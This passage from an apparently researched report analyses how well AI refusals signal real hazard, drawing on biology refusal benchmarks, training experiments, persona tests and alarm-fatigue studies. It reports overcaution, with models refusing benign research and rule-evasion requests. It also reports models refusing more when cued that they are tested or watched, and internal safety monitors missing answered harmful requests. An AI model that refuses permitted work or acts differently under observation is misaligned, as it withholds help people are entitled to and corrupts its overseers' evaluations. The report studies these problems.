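Yuan and colleagues also wrote 30 harmless scenarios that run over many turns, including one set in a civilisation where all the apparently dangerous acts depend on magic. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused only 3.9% of the safe single prompts, complied fully in 70% of the first five turns and 56% of the first twenty. The remaining turns include partial refusals, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that single-prompt tests understate how often a model refuses, fully or partly, during a long task. Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to earlier answers that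 don't fit the scenario, which become part of the model's input and lead later answers to depart further from it.

### A biology test that changes only the target

*RefusalBench: Why Refusal Rate Misranks Frontier LLMs on Biological Research Prompts* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) controls the comparison more tightly, using 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. Its benchmark is unrelated to the test of the same name by Muhamed and colleagues. The prompts in each set give the model the same protein-design task and differ only in the protein. In one set, the model must design a molecule that binds tightly to a human growth-factor receptor (benign), a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), or a staphylococcal toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents (dual-use). Another 15 prompts openly request help in making something more harmful, and the researchers expected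 any well-aligned model to refuse these at least 95% of the time.

In May 2026, 19 models each received every prompt five times, and a panel of three other models classified the main responses. The table gives the results for seven of the 19. The last two columns are calculated from the rates, with benign prompts counted as harmless and dual-use prompts as hazardous.

| Model | All 141 prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Factor on the odds after a refusal | Factor on the odds after no refusal |
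|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 1.04 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 1.3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 3.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 27 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 9.8 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 4.5 | 0.86 |

For Grok 4.20, the likelihood ratio is 81.7% divided by 3.0%, or about 27. The 3.0% is seven refusals in 235 attempts, and sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%, which gives a ratio between 14 and 56. The real uncertainty is greater, because five attempts at the same prompt tend to have the same result. The zeros in the Claude rows are also uncertain. No dual-use prompt got through in 235 attempts, but the true miss rate could still be about 1%.

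Kimi K2.6 refused more than any other model, but its refusals carry almost no information about hazard because it refused benign prompts nearly as often as dual-use ones. A refusal rate counts warranted and unwarranted refusals alike, so a model can rank higher by making more of either. Weidener and colleagues prefer Youden's J, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate but first by Youden's J, at 0.79, while Kimi K2.6 scores 0.04.

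Youden's J can mislead someone interpreting a single refusal. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super refused 16 of its 235 dual-use attempts and one of its 235 benign attempts. Its J is only 0.06 because the model missed nearly all the dual-use attempts, yet its refusals had a likelihood ratio of 16. That ratio rests on one false refusal, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

Such figures can go out of date with a single new version of a model. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and 21 of those were benign. These counts use the majority result of five attempts at each prompt. The hit rate was already at its ceiling, so the added refusals could only make a refusal weaker evidence of hazard, and its likelihood ratio fell from 3.0 to 1.3.

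How informative a refusal is also depends on the task. Across the four Claude models tested, the refusal rate for benign prompts was 10% for predicting a protein's structure and 84% for designing an enzyme. All four models refused every dual-use prompt in both categories. A refusal therefore multiplied the odds that a prompt was dual-use by about 10 in structure prediction but only by 1.2 in enzyme design, and a laboratory that relied on the average for all tasks would be wrong about both.

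Weidener and colleagues counted provider blocks as refusals. On the 15 openly harmful prompts, every refusal from a Claude model was a block by Anthropic's filter. In the main test, 2,218 of the 2,223 Claude refusals had the same reason code, which they interpret as a sign of a few stock templates rather than case-by-case reasoning. They conclude that their figures describe Anthropic's service as customers reach it, with whatever mix of model training and filtering that involves. An operator therefore can't use the Claude rows to judge how much to trust a refusal written by the model itself.

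### When the hazard is hidden in a file

The dual-use prompts name the pathogen or toxin, so a model can react to the name. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) includes 46 hazardous tasks, written by fourteen specialists, in which the danger becomes apparent only when someone analyses the attached data. In one, the user requests help producing the protein in a sequence file, and the protein is a toxin. The benchmark also includes 61 routine tasks, which come from published research and often contain alarming words. In one of these, the user requests molecules that bind to cobra toxin, as work on antivenom might require.

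Sixteen configurations, each a model combined with the software that lets it open files and run programs, received these tasks three times. They refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine work more often than hazardous work. Configurations running Claude Opus had the highest rates in both groups. If the same configuration had both of the highest rates, its likelihood ratio is 62 ÷ 74, or 0.84, and a refusal from it makes a hazard slightly less likely.

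That result depends on how the authors chose the tasks. They kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks, while the routine ones were full of them. One would expect the opposite pattern in ordinary use, where some people with bad intentions ask plainly, so a filter that reacts to words would do better there than in this test. The test does give good evidence that refusals follow the wording. Configurations that refused many routine tasks also refused many hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91, although the two groups shared little except technical language that a filter might recognise.

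Wintermute and colleagues separated provider blocks from model refusals by searching the record of each run for the notice or flag left by the provider's filter. A judge model then read the remaining runs to see whether the tested model had declined. Most refusals were blocks. For GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined 4%. The 4% probably understates the model's own caution, because the total includes tasks the filter blocked before the model could decline them.

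Wintermute and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when asked to do the work. The researchers consider this promising but call the estimates preliminary. In one configuration, however, GPT-5.5 itself also rejected 20% of the routine tasks, on top of the 40% that the filter blocked. Asking the model to look for danger seems to have made it more likely to reject any task, and the gain in detection was small by comparison.

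The two biology tests show how much a hit rate depends on whether the hazard is visible. Grok 4.20 refused 82% of the prompts that named a dangerous agent, but about 13% of the tasks whose danger lay in the data.

### A combined score for many models

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a single number for comparing models, on 1 December 2026. The index combines four public tests, including a version of OR-Bench, with a fifth that the company developed to check whether common tricks can get round refusals. Another component, FORTRESS-AA, is named after *FORTRESS* (2025), a test that pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts on national security and public safety with a harmless counterpart.

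The index averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on the first. This keeps a model that refuses everything from coming first, but very different models can get the same score. For example, if the first share counts double in a simple weighted average (an invented weighting), a model that refuses 100% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones scores 87%, and so does a model that refuses 82% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones. A refusal from the first model multiplies the odds that the request is harmful by 2.5, and a refusal from the second multiplies them by about 20. The index may still suit a buyer who worries most about harmful requests being answered, but an operator who has just received a refusal needs the two rates separately.

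Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through their developers' own services and ran open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. It did this to imitate a motivated attacker, who would switch off any filter he controlled. A proprietary model's score can therefore include blocks by the provider's filters, while an open-weight model's score reflects the model alone. A company that runs an open-weight model behind its own filter will see more refusals than the index suggests, both correct refusals and false alarms.

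### Errors in counting refusals

All these rates depend on which responses are counted as refusals. The easiest method is to search each response for phrases such as "I cannot", and the results on Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page come from a search of this kind. Zhang and colleagues rejected this method because it misses subtle refusals. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the responses instead, which is a problem because it was also one of the 29 models they tested.

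For plain refusals, the choice of detection method makes little difference. Weidener and colleagues used phrase matching for their 15 openly harmful prompts and compared it with their panel of judges on 150 responses from the main test. The two methods agreed on 97.3% of the responses. In all four disagreements, phrase matching missed a hedged refusal that the panel recognised.

Model judges can fail in less predictable ways. In a follow-up experiment comparing different standing instructions, Weidener and colleagues had to replace two of their three judges. One replacement, Writer's Palmyra X5, labelled 58% of responses as non-responsive, while the other two judges gave that label to 17% and 10.5% of the same responses. When the researchers checked, they found long technical answers. They dropped the label from their count of refusals for that experiment, but a team that used only Palmyra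 X5 and never read the responses would have reported many refusals that did not happen.

An accurate count of refusals can also include many responses that aren't warnings. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two models to complete sentences from Wikipedia and counted any failure to do so as a refusal. They found these failures with a keyword search, and when they checked 504 responses by hand, the search had flagged no completed sentences and missed very few failures. Of the 1,743 responses they counted, only 38 cited a policy or flatly declined. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. The broad definition suited their study, which examined whether some users get worse service than others, but an operator looking for signs of danger would have to discard the evasions, which made up 98% of the count.

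Partial answers cause the largest disagreements. In the FalseReject test, DeepSeek-R1 failed to comply with 12.5% of the harmless requests. When Zhang and colleagues also gave credit for answers that left out risky parts but were still useful, the failure rate fell to 0.3%. Either figure could be reported as the model's false-refusal rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of the dual-use biology prompts and fully answered 16%. Most of its responses gave partial help with caveats. Whether those responses count as warnings depends on the content of the caveats, which a yes-or-no count doesn't record.

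Weidener and colleagues define refusal inconsistently. Their methods section counts direct refusals and non-responsive answers, while their results count direct and indirect refusals. They also give two figures for how often DeepSeek R1 refused benign prompts, 0.4% in the main results and 11.9% in the supplement. The second figure is based on a different selection of results or a broader definition, and non-responsive answers probably account for much of the difference. Because there are so few refusals in the harmless group, a change of this size would greatly alter the likelihood ratio.

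The order of the prompts can also cause refusals. Gupta (2026), in *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, gave four models 400 vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical prompts to test whether they would answer when they should have asked for clarification or declined. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 produced what the study called a refusal cascade on the ambiguous prompts. Gupta had run the prompts in sequence within a continuing session, so earlier material was still in the context when each new prompt arrived. In a revised analysis with a fresh session for every prompt and three repetitions, the cascade disappeared, and Gupta concluded that the sequence had caused it.

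When an agent refuses many times in one long session, the first refusal may be evidence about the request, but the later ones may only reflect that the session already contains a refusal. An operator can check this easily by submitting the later requests again in a clean session.

Even in clean sessions, a model may refuse a request on one run and accept it on the next, because its output is partly random. Wintermute and colleagues report such inconsistency between runs. Repeated runs make an average over many prompts more reliable, but a single attempt is weak evidence of how a model will treat a particular prompt. BioSecBench-Refusal counted runs that produced no usable result, about 10% of its 5,136 runs, as not blocked. This lowers the measured refusal rates, and if one group of tasks failed more often than the other, it would distort the comparison between them.

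### Labels, and the mix of requests

The labels are disputable. The dual-use prompts in the biology RefusalBench have a legitimate research context; for example, a molecule that binds a toxin might become a treatment. If these requests are acceptable, the 82% that Grok 4.20 refused are false alarms rather than hits. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of these refusals were right without experts to judge each case.

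Using their 15 openly harmful prompts as the hazardous group avoids this problem but changes the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96% of them, which would raise its likelihood ratio from 4.5 to 25. GPT-5.4 Mini refused only 11%, so its ratio would fall from 9.8 to 2.5. The phrase search used for these prompts may have missed some of GPT-5.4 Mini's hedged refusals. Still, which model has the better record depends on which group of prompts the reader accepts as hazardous.

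Some refusals of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal may not be false alarms. Wintermute and colleagues say that these tasks are not perfectly safe and that an ideal agent might refuse some of them. A provider serving anonymous members of the public might want its model to decline some of the tasks, while one serving verified scientists would not. The same model's refusal of the same request could therefore be right on one service and wrong on the other.

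Artificial Analysis restricts its index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, which makes the labels harder to dispute. It leaves out manipulation, bias and matters such as data privacy where the right response depends on context. The index therefore omits many of the cases where an operator would most want to know whether a refusal was justified.

Standing instructions also affect the rates. Weidener and colleagues gave every model the same neutral instruction to be a helpful research assistant and answer as completely as possible. When they tried four alternatives on five of the models, the two Claude models' overall refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points. The other three models' rates varied by 27 to 87 points, mostly because of an instruction to refuse when in doubt. A published rate for one of those three models is of little use to an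 operator whose instructions differ.

The test sets contain far more hazards than most workplaces do. Hazardous tasks make up 43% of BioSecBench-Refusal. Among the benign and dual-use prompts in the biology RefusalBench, half are labelled hazardous, and these account for 96% of Grok 4.20's refusals. If only one in a hundred of a laboratory's requests were dual-use, and the model refused each kind at the same rate as in the test, about 22% of its refusals would be genuine warnings. The laboratory's harmless requests would probably be easier to recognise than the test's, which would raise that figure, but only a count of refusals on the laboratory's own work could show by how much.

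## Experiments on what triggers a refusal

A labelled test can show that a model refuses dangerous requests more often than harmless ones, but not which features of the text trigger the refusals. A model that had only learned to react to the word "poison" would refuse harmless questions from toxicologists and would miss a poisoner who used other words. To find out which features matter, researchers change one feature of a request, or of the model's training, and hold the rest fixed.

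### Alarming words in harmless requests

An experiment in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming vocabulary separately. The model refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words, and 59% of the harmless requests that contained them. Among requests with alarming words, a refusal therefore multiplies the odds that the request is harmful by only about 1.7 (100 ÷ 59). Because the model refused every harmful request, the experiment could not show whether alarming words help a model catch harmful requests that it might otherwise answer.

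Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, examined how models learn to refuse harmless prompts that look toxic. They trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. As training went on, the models refused more toxic prompts, but also more lookalikes such as "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. By the time two of the models were refusing over 90% of toxic prompts, they were also refusing over 20% of the lookalikes.

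Lu and colleagues' explanation is that training a model on one prompt changes its response to every other prompt, and changes it more for prompts the model processes similarly. They measured this similarity on small sets of prompts and found that it was high between toxic prompts and their lookalikes throughout training, so teaching the model to refuse toxic prompts also taught it to refuse the lookalikes. Partway through training, the model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms. When the researchers added an earlier training stage that made the model process toxic prompts and lookalikes differently, false refusals fell while the model still refused toxic prompts, which supports their explanation.

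### The form of the training answers

Training examples also differ in how they word a refusal. Many begin with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then give a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the same 256 harmful training requests and changed only the answers. They trained some models on the stock sentence and the reason together, and others on only one of the two. Another version used reasons that named the requested action, for example "counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "this kind of behavior is illegal".

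The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The harmless requests come from two tests of alarming-looking prompts, and the harmful ones from a test called MaliciousInstruct. The last two columns are calculated from the rates.

| Training answer | Harmless requests not fully answered | Harmful requests refused | Factor on the odds of harm after a refusal | Factor on the odds of harm after an answer |
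|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence and reason | 60% | 98% | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Stock sentence only | 54% | 98% | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| Reason only | 35% | 94% | 2.7 | 0.09 |
| Reason that names the action | 25% | 95% | 3.8 | 0.07 |

Removing the stock sentence made refusals more informative but also led to a few more harmful answers. The two lower rows have a slightly worse hit rate on this test, although all four versions refused between 96% and 98% of requests on a second test of harmful requests. Kim and Kim found the same pattern in false refusals with Mistral-7B.

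The apology was only part of the problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the model again failed to answer more than half of the harmless requests. Using fifteen different wordings of the refusal did less damage than using a single fixed one, but more than using none. The model seems to easily associate a fixed opening with surface features that the harmful training requests share. The researchers inspected 79 harmless prompts by hand. For the model trained with the stock sentence, the most influential words were risky-sounding in 61% of cases. For the model trained on reasons alone, they were meaningful parts of the request in 99% of cases.

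In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock sentence only where the training request contained one chosen word, such as "shoot". This model answered 72% of harmless requests containing "shoot", compared with 88% for the model trained on reasons alone. They repeated this with "drug", "kill", "money" and "steal", and each time the model trained against a word answered fewer requests containing it than any other version. Some effects are small. There were 50 test requests per word, so the drop for "kill", from 82% to 76%, is three requests. Compliance on "money" fell from 60% to 42% even in the models trained against other words, so only the further fall to 36% is specific to that word.

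These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and a small amount of safety training, while commercial developers use far more data and several training methods. The results show that the form of the answers can cause false refusals, but not how many of a commercial model's false refusals it causes.

Such training can also change the wording of refusals. When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained on reasons alone replied that this was illegal and dangerous and suggested seeking professional help. It withheld the instructions without writing "I cannot". An operator who searches for such phrases would miss this refusal, so a model with more informative refusals might appear to give fewer warnings than it does.

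### Personas and the wording of a task

Safety training can also make a model refuse because of the people a request mentions. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to do three harmless classification tasks as a given kind of person would: judging whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, and how offensive it is. They used 15 descriptions of the person, such as "a Black person" or "a woman", and worded each task in nine ways.

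On average, the models refused 1.4% of the logic questions, 5.6% of the politeness ratings and 14.7% of the offensiveness ratings. Averaged over models and tasks, they refused 14.7% of requests that named a Black person, 12.3% of those that named a White person and 4.3% of those that named a man. In some models the persona accounted for nearly all the refusals. Qwen1.5-32B, for example, refused 17% of the offensiveness ratings when the prompt named a persona and none when it did not.

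Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. That ranking is an average, and wording mattered a great deal for some models. Gemma2-9B refused 39.7% of offensiveness ratings when the prompt was open-ended, but only 13.2% across all three answer formats. The formats were about equally common, so almost all of its refusals must have come from the open-ended prompts. When instructed to answer only with a label, the model nearly always did.

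The researchers counted refusals with a phrase search that included replies in which the model said it lacked context or had no personal opinions, so some of the refusals were "cannot" refusals rather than warnings. The models are also old, and the rates fell to nearly zero in later Llama and Qwen models, though they rose from Gemma to Gemma 2. The method carries over to current systems better than the numbers do. An operator who suspects that a refusal depends on a person's race or religion can change only that detail and run the request again.

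### Rules that do not deserve to be followed

In the experiments so far, the refused requests were harmless and only looked bad. A request can also involve actually breaking a rule and still do no harm. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studied such requests, such as a tenant asking for help getting round a housing policy that discriminates against families.

The researchers had a language model write 1,290 cases in which a user asks for help with evading a rule. In the control cases, the rule was fair and properly applied. In the others, it had a defect: the authority had no right to impose it, its content was unjust or absurd, someone had applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person could defend the rule. They then gave the cases to 18 model configurations and counted a response as help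 only if the user could act on it.

The models declined to help in 95.8% of the control cases and 75.4% of the cases with a defective rule. After a refusal, the odds that the rule deserved to be followed were therefore less than 1.3 times what they had been before. Some requests called for knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as how to break into computers, which would justify a refusal whatever the rule. When Pattison and colleagues left those out, the models still declined 59.6% of requests to evade a defective rule, and the factor rose only to about 1.6.

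Models that helped more often were not much better at distinguishing defective rules from sound ones. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the requests to evade defective rules, the highest share of any model, but it also helped with a third of the requests to evade sound ones, and its refusals had a factor of 1.6. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 11% of the requests to evade defective rules, so their refusals could not have had a factor above about 1.1 even if they had declined every request to evade sound rules.

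In 56.5% of the refusals in defective-rule cases, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed before they declined. The true share is probably lower, because the model that classified the responses found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. Still, when a refusal includes a comment that the rule looks unjust, the operator gets two separate pieces of information, and the comment may be more useful than the refusal.

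A cautious developer could defend this behaviour. A model has only the user's account, and a user who wants to evade a fair rule can easily describe it as unfair. Pattison and colleagues wrote their cases so that a careful reader could recognise the defect from the text, but in ordinary use the user's account may be false. Declining all such requests might be a sensible policy, but each refusal would still be a sign that the request involves breaking a rule, and only weak evidence that anyone would be hurt.

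In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, models refused about 6% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. If we compare that rate with the 75.4% here, a refusal would multiply the odds that a request involves breaking some rule by about 12. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different models and prompts. An operator who sees such a refusal should ask whose rule the request would break and what would happen as a result. If the rule is one of the company's own controls, the company may want to know about the attempt even if no one could be injured.

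### Cues that the model is being tested

Researchers measure hit rates in tests, and a model may behave differently when told it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 benign prompts in English and five Indian languages. They placed one of five short introductions before each prompt. The plainest, the deployment cue, said only that the model was a helpful assistant. The most explicit added that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation that a review team would score.

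With the explicit cue, the models refused more harmful prompts in all 24 combinations of model and language, by 13.8 percentage points on average. They also refused more benign prompts, by 3.9 points. Two of the other introductions help separate the effect of testing from that of observation alone. Both said that the company logged the responses, but one said this was for product improvement and the other said that an AI safety team would review them. The models refused more harmful prompts with the safety-team introduction in all 24 combinations, by 4.6 points on average, although it never mentioned a test.

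If a model can tell that a benchmark is a test, its measured hit rate may therefore be too high for ordinary use. In the Indian languages, the explicit cue raised refusals of harmful prompts by 14.4 percentage points and refusals of benign prompts from 6.9% to 11.3%. Suppose the hit rate is 75% in ordinary use, an invented figure, and so 89.4% in the test. An answer without a refusal would then divide the odds of harm by about 8 in the test but by less than 4 in ordinary use. A refusal would multiply the odds by about 8 in the test and about 11 in ordinary use, because the cue raises the false-alarm rate by a larger proportion than the hit rate. An operator who relied on the test would be too reassured when the model answered and would slightly underrate its refusals as warnings.

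It is uncertain how much of this applies to real benchmarks, because most of them don't tell the model that it is being tested. The model has to infer this from the prompt and then act on it, and Garg and colleagues cite evidence that the inference often has little effect on behavior. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test, and Sheshadri and colleagues found a difference in compliance of more than 1% in only five of 25 models. The explicit cue may also work partly as an instruction, since a model told that a safety team will score its answers may treat this as a request for caution. The experiment used models of 24 to 72 billion parameters with their reasoning modes off, so it provides little evidence about the largest current systems.

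An operator can test whether the setting changes how often a model refuses, even without knowing why it would. They could submit the same harmful and harmless requests twice, once in a benchmark's bare format and once with the company's usual instructions and realistic files. If the model refuses fewer of the harmful requests in the realistic setting, the operator should use that lower rate when judging how well refusals warn of hazard.

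### Whether an internal reading would warn better

Even if a model's refusals depend on words, rules and cues as well as danger, the model might still contain a better signal of danger that its behaviour does not show. A language model converts each piece of text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look in these activations for directions, which are patterns that grow stronger when the text has some property. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues linked refusal to a single direction in a range of open models, which tend to refuse when their activations lie far along it.

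*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argued that this direction mostly represents the refusal itself, rather than harmfulness, as many researchers had thought. The team read the activations of three open models at the end of the user's instruction and at the end of the formatting that follows it. Activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model refused at the end of the formatting. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, its activations at the end of the instruction still resembled those for other harmless requests, so the model had in some sense represented the request as harmless and refused it anyway.

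To test whether the two directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the model if a harmless request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". Shifting the activations towards harmfulness tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while shifting them towards refusal generally left it at "No". Only the harmfulness shift changed the model's assessment of the request; the refusal shift just made the model more inclined to refuse.

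Later results are mixed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in the open model GPT-OSS, the harm reading separated harmful from harmless text very well, with averages about five standard deviations apart. The harm and refusal directions had a similarity of 0.16, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. But shifting the harm reading had a reliable effect only in a Qwen model, where it reversed a third of the model's judgements. An apparent effect in a Llama model disappeared under a stricter control.

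*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* also gives a reason to distrust low similarity scores. An early analysis found a similarity of about 0.1, which was interpreted to mean that refusal and harm were separate. But the low score depended heavily on harmless requests with alarming words, which the model often refused. When harm and vocabulary were varied separately, refusal depended mainly on harm and secondarily on vocabulary. This weakens the claim that refusal and harm are separate in general, but not the finding that matters most to someone checking a refusal, because the harmless requests with alarming words still had a low average harm reading, 0.23, compared with 0.98 for the harmful ones.

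Zhao and colleagues turned their harm reading into a classifier and tested it on the three models' mistakes. It correctly labelled 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused, and 55% to 94% of the harmful requests that they had answered. The reading could therefore identify many false alarms, and it might also flag some of the harmful requests that the models answer.

The second use looks less promising in newer work. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compared versions of the same harmful requests that differed in how openly they stated their aim. When the aim was less explicit, the model refused less often and its internal harm reading also fell. Karne set three internal monitors, including a version of the classifier by Zhao and colleagues, to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Among the least explicit requests, the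 monitors caught 66% to 71% of those the model refused but only 21% to 24% of those it answered.

A flag on an answered request would still be informative. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would multiply the odds of harm by more than 20. But such flags would be missing in more than three-quarters of the harmful cases, so once the model has answered, the absence of a flag would lower the remaining odds of harm by only about a fifth. Different thresholds may explain part of the gap between these results and the earlier ones, since Zhao and colleagues assigned each request to the nearer group without limiting false alarms to 1%.

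The internal harm reading therefore seems more useful for checking a refusal than for replacing it. If the model refuses a request that contains alarming words and the reading is low, the words are the more likely cause. A high reading supports the refusal, but less than an independent opinion would, because the same wording can both raise the reading and trigger the refusal.

Only people with access to a model's activations can make such a check, which in practice means the developer or an operator who runs an open model. Building a reliable reading is also difficult. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) set out to explain why models handle encoded prompts badly. A model might recognise the harm but fail to act on it, which calls for a better link between recognition and refusal, or it might not recognise the harm at all, which calls for better safety training. Refusal rates cannot distinguish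 these two faults. The paper tried to distinguish them using activations, but withdrew that attempt because its probe did not meet the paper's own standard.

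## Experiments on people: how false alarms change operators' responses

A refusal can be good evidence of a hazard and still protect nobody if the person who receives it has stopped taking refusals seriously. Psychologists studied this problem with alarms in cockpits, control rooms and factories long before language models existed. In the crying-wolf effect, the subject of Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, people respond to true alarms more slowly or less often after many false ones. The people in these studies responded to lights, tones and recorded voices, so the results apply to AI refusals only by analogy, and the analogy holds better for some results than for others.

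### Responding to only a share of the alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding mental and manual task and interrupted it with alarms. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or to none. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind that paper, also reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task modestly changed the students' responses.

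Probability matching is a poor policy when all the alarms look alike. Suppose that a quarter of alarms are true and that someone responds to a quarter of them at random. They will handle 62.5% of the alarms correctly (6.25% are true and get a response, and 56.25% are false and get none). Ignoring every alarm would be correct 75% of the time. If a miss does more than three times as much harm as a needless response, responding to every alarm is better. Whatever the harms are, one of these two policies is at least as good as responding to some alarms at random, because a random choice is no more likely to pick a true alarm than a false one.

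Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) examined individual strategies more closely in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic while an alarm system flagged containers of bad product. The system flagged 80% of the bad containers and 40% of the good ones, so an alarm always doubled the odds that a container was bad. The researchers varied only how common bad containers were, so the predictive value of an alarm was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. The students practised with feedback and then saw the true figures for their group, but they could not check individual alarms.

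When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 of the 21 students responded to nearly all of them. In the three groups where at most half were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 responded to some and not others, and three responded to practically all. The group averages resembled probability matching, which means responding to alarms about as often as they are true. For example, when 10% of alarms were true, the students responded to about 16% of them in the second half of the experiment. But these averages combined students who ignored almost every alarm with students who responded fairly often. The students who mixed their responses tended to respond more often than matching predicts, acting on 66% of alarms when half were true.

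If a company finds that its staff follow up half of all refusals, it can't tell from that average alone whether each employee follows up some refusals or half of the employees have stopped reading them.

The experiment also shows that people can respond very differently to the same warning device depending on how common the hazard is. The alarm was equally informative in every group, but most students obeyed it when bad containers were common, and many ignored it when they were rare. Staff might likewise heed a model's refusals at a firm that receives many hazardous requests and dismiss them at a firm that receives few, even if each refusal multiplies the odds of hazard by the same factor at both.

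### What changes when people can check an alarm

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 new students inspect a container before deciding what to do. An inspection always gave the right answer, but it took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do any arithmetic. The crying-wolf effect almost disappeared. When only 10% or 30% of alarms were true, the students inspected almost all the flagged containers, and nobody ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

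Students made better decisions with the less trustworthy alarms. They handled 98% of alarms correctly when 10% were true, but only 82% when 70% were true, because in the second case they often acted on the alarm without checking. Checking also reduced the number of arithmetic tasks they completed, to about 61 in the three groups with the lowest predictive values, compared with about 75 in the first experiment, where students could not check.

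The researchers then made checking harder, and an additional task seems to have discouraged it more than a longer inspection did. In the third experiment, an inspection took about 14 seconds, and the 60 students inspected only slightly fewer containers. The fourth experiment went back to the shorter inspection but gave another 60 students an additional task to do at the same time. When 10% of alarms were true, the students now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% or 50% were true, students still usually checked.

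In all three experiments with inspections, the students were more willing to risk a needless response than a miss. If 90% of alarms are true, obeying one without checking is wrong 10% of the time, and if 10% are true, ignoring one is also wrong 10% of the time. Both errors lost the same number of points in the second experiment, yet the students often obeyed without checking when 90% of alarms were true and nearly always checked when 10% were. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the story about a chemical plant may have made a miss feel worse, or that people generally tolerate errors from following a machine's advice better than errors from ignoring it.

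### Compliance and reliance

Compliance with an alarm means acting when it sounds, and reliance on it means relaxing when it is silent, for example by turning to other work. Meyer, who introduced the distinction in 2001, argued that false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses only reliance. Someone who sees many false alarms has no reason to distrust silence, and someone who sees many misses should still respond promptly when the alarm sounds.

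Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students in four groups of eight. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the trials, the gauge left its safe range and the students had to press a key. One group had no help. The other three had a synthesised voice that announced failures, and the researchers told each group whether its voice was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials.

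| | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures announced, out of 40 | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms in 40 trials without a failure | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Share of alarms that were true | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Chance of a failure when the aid was silent | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Average time to respond after a true alarm | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

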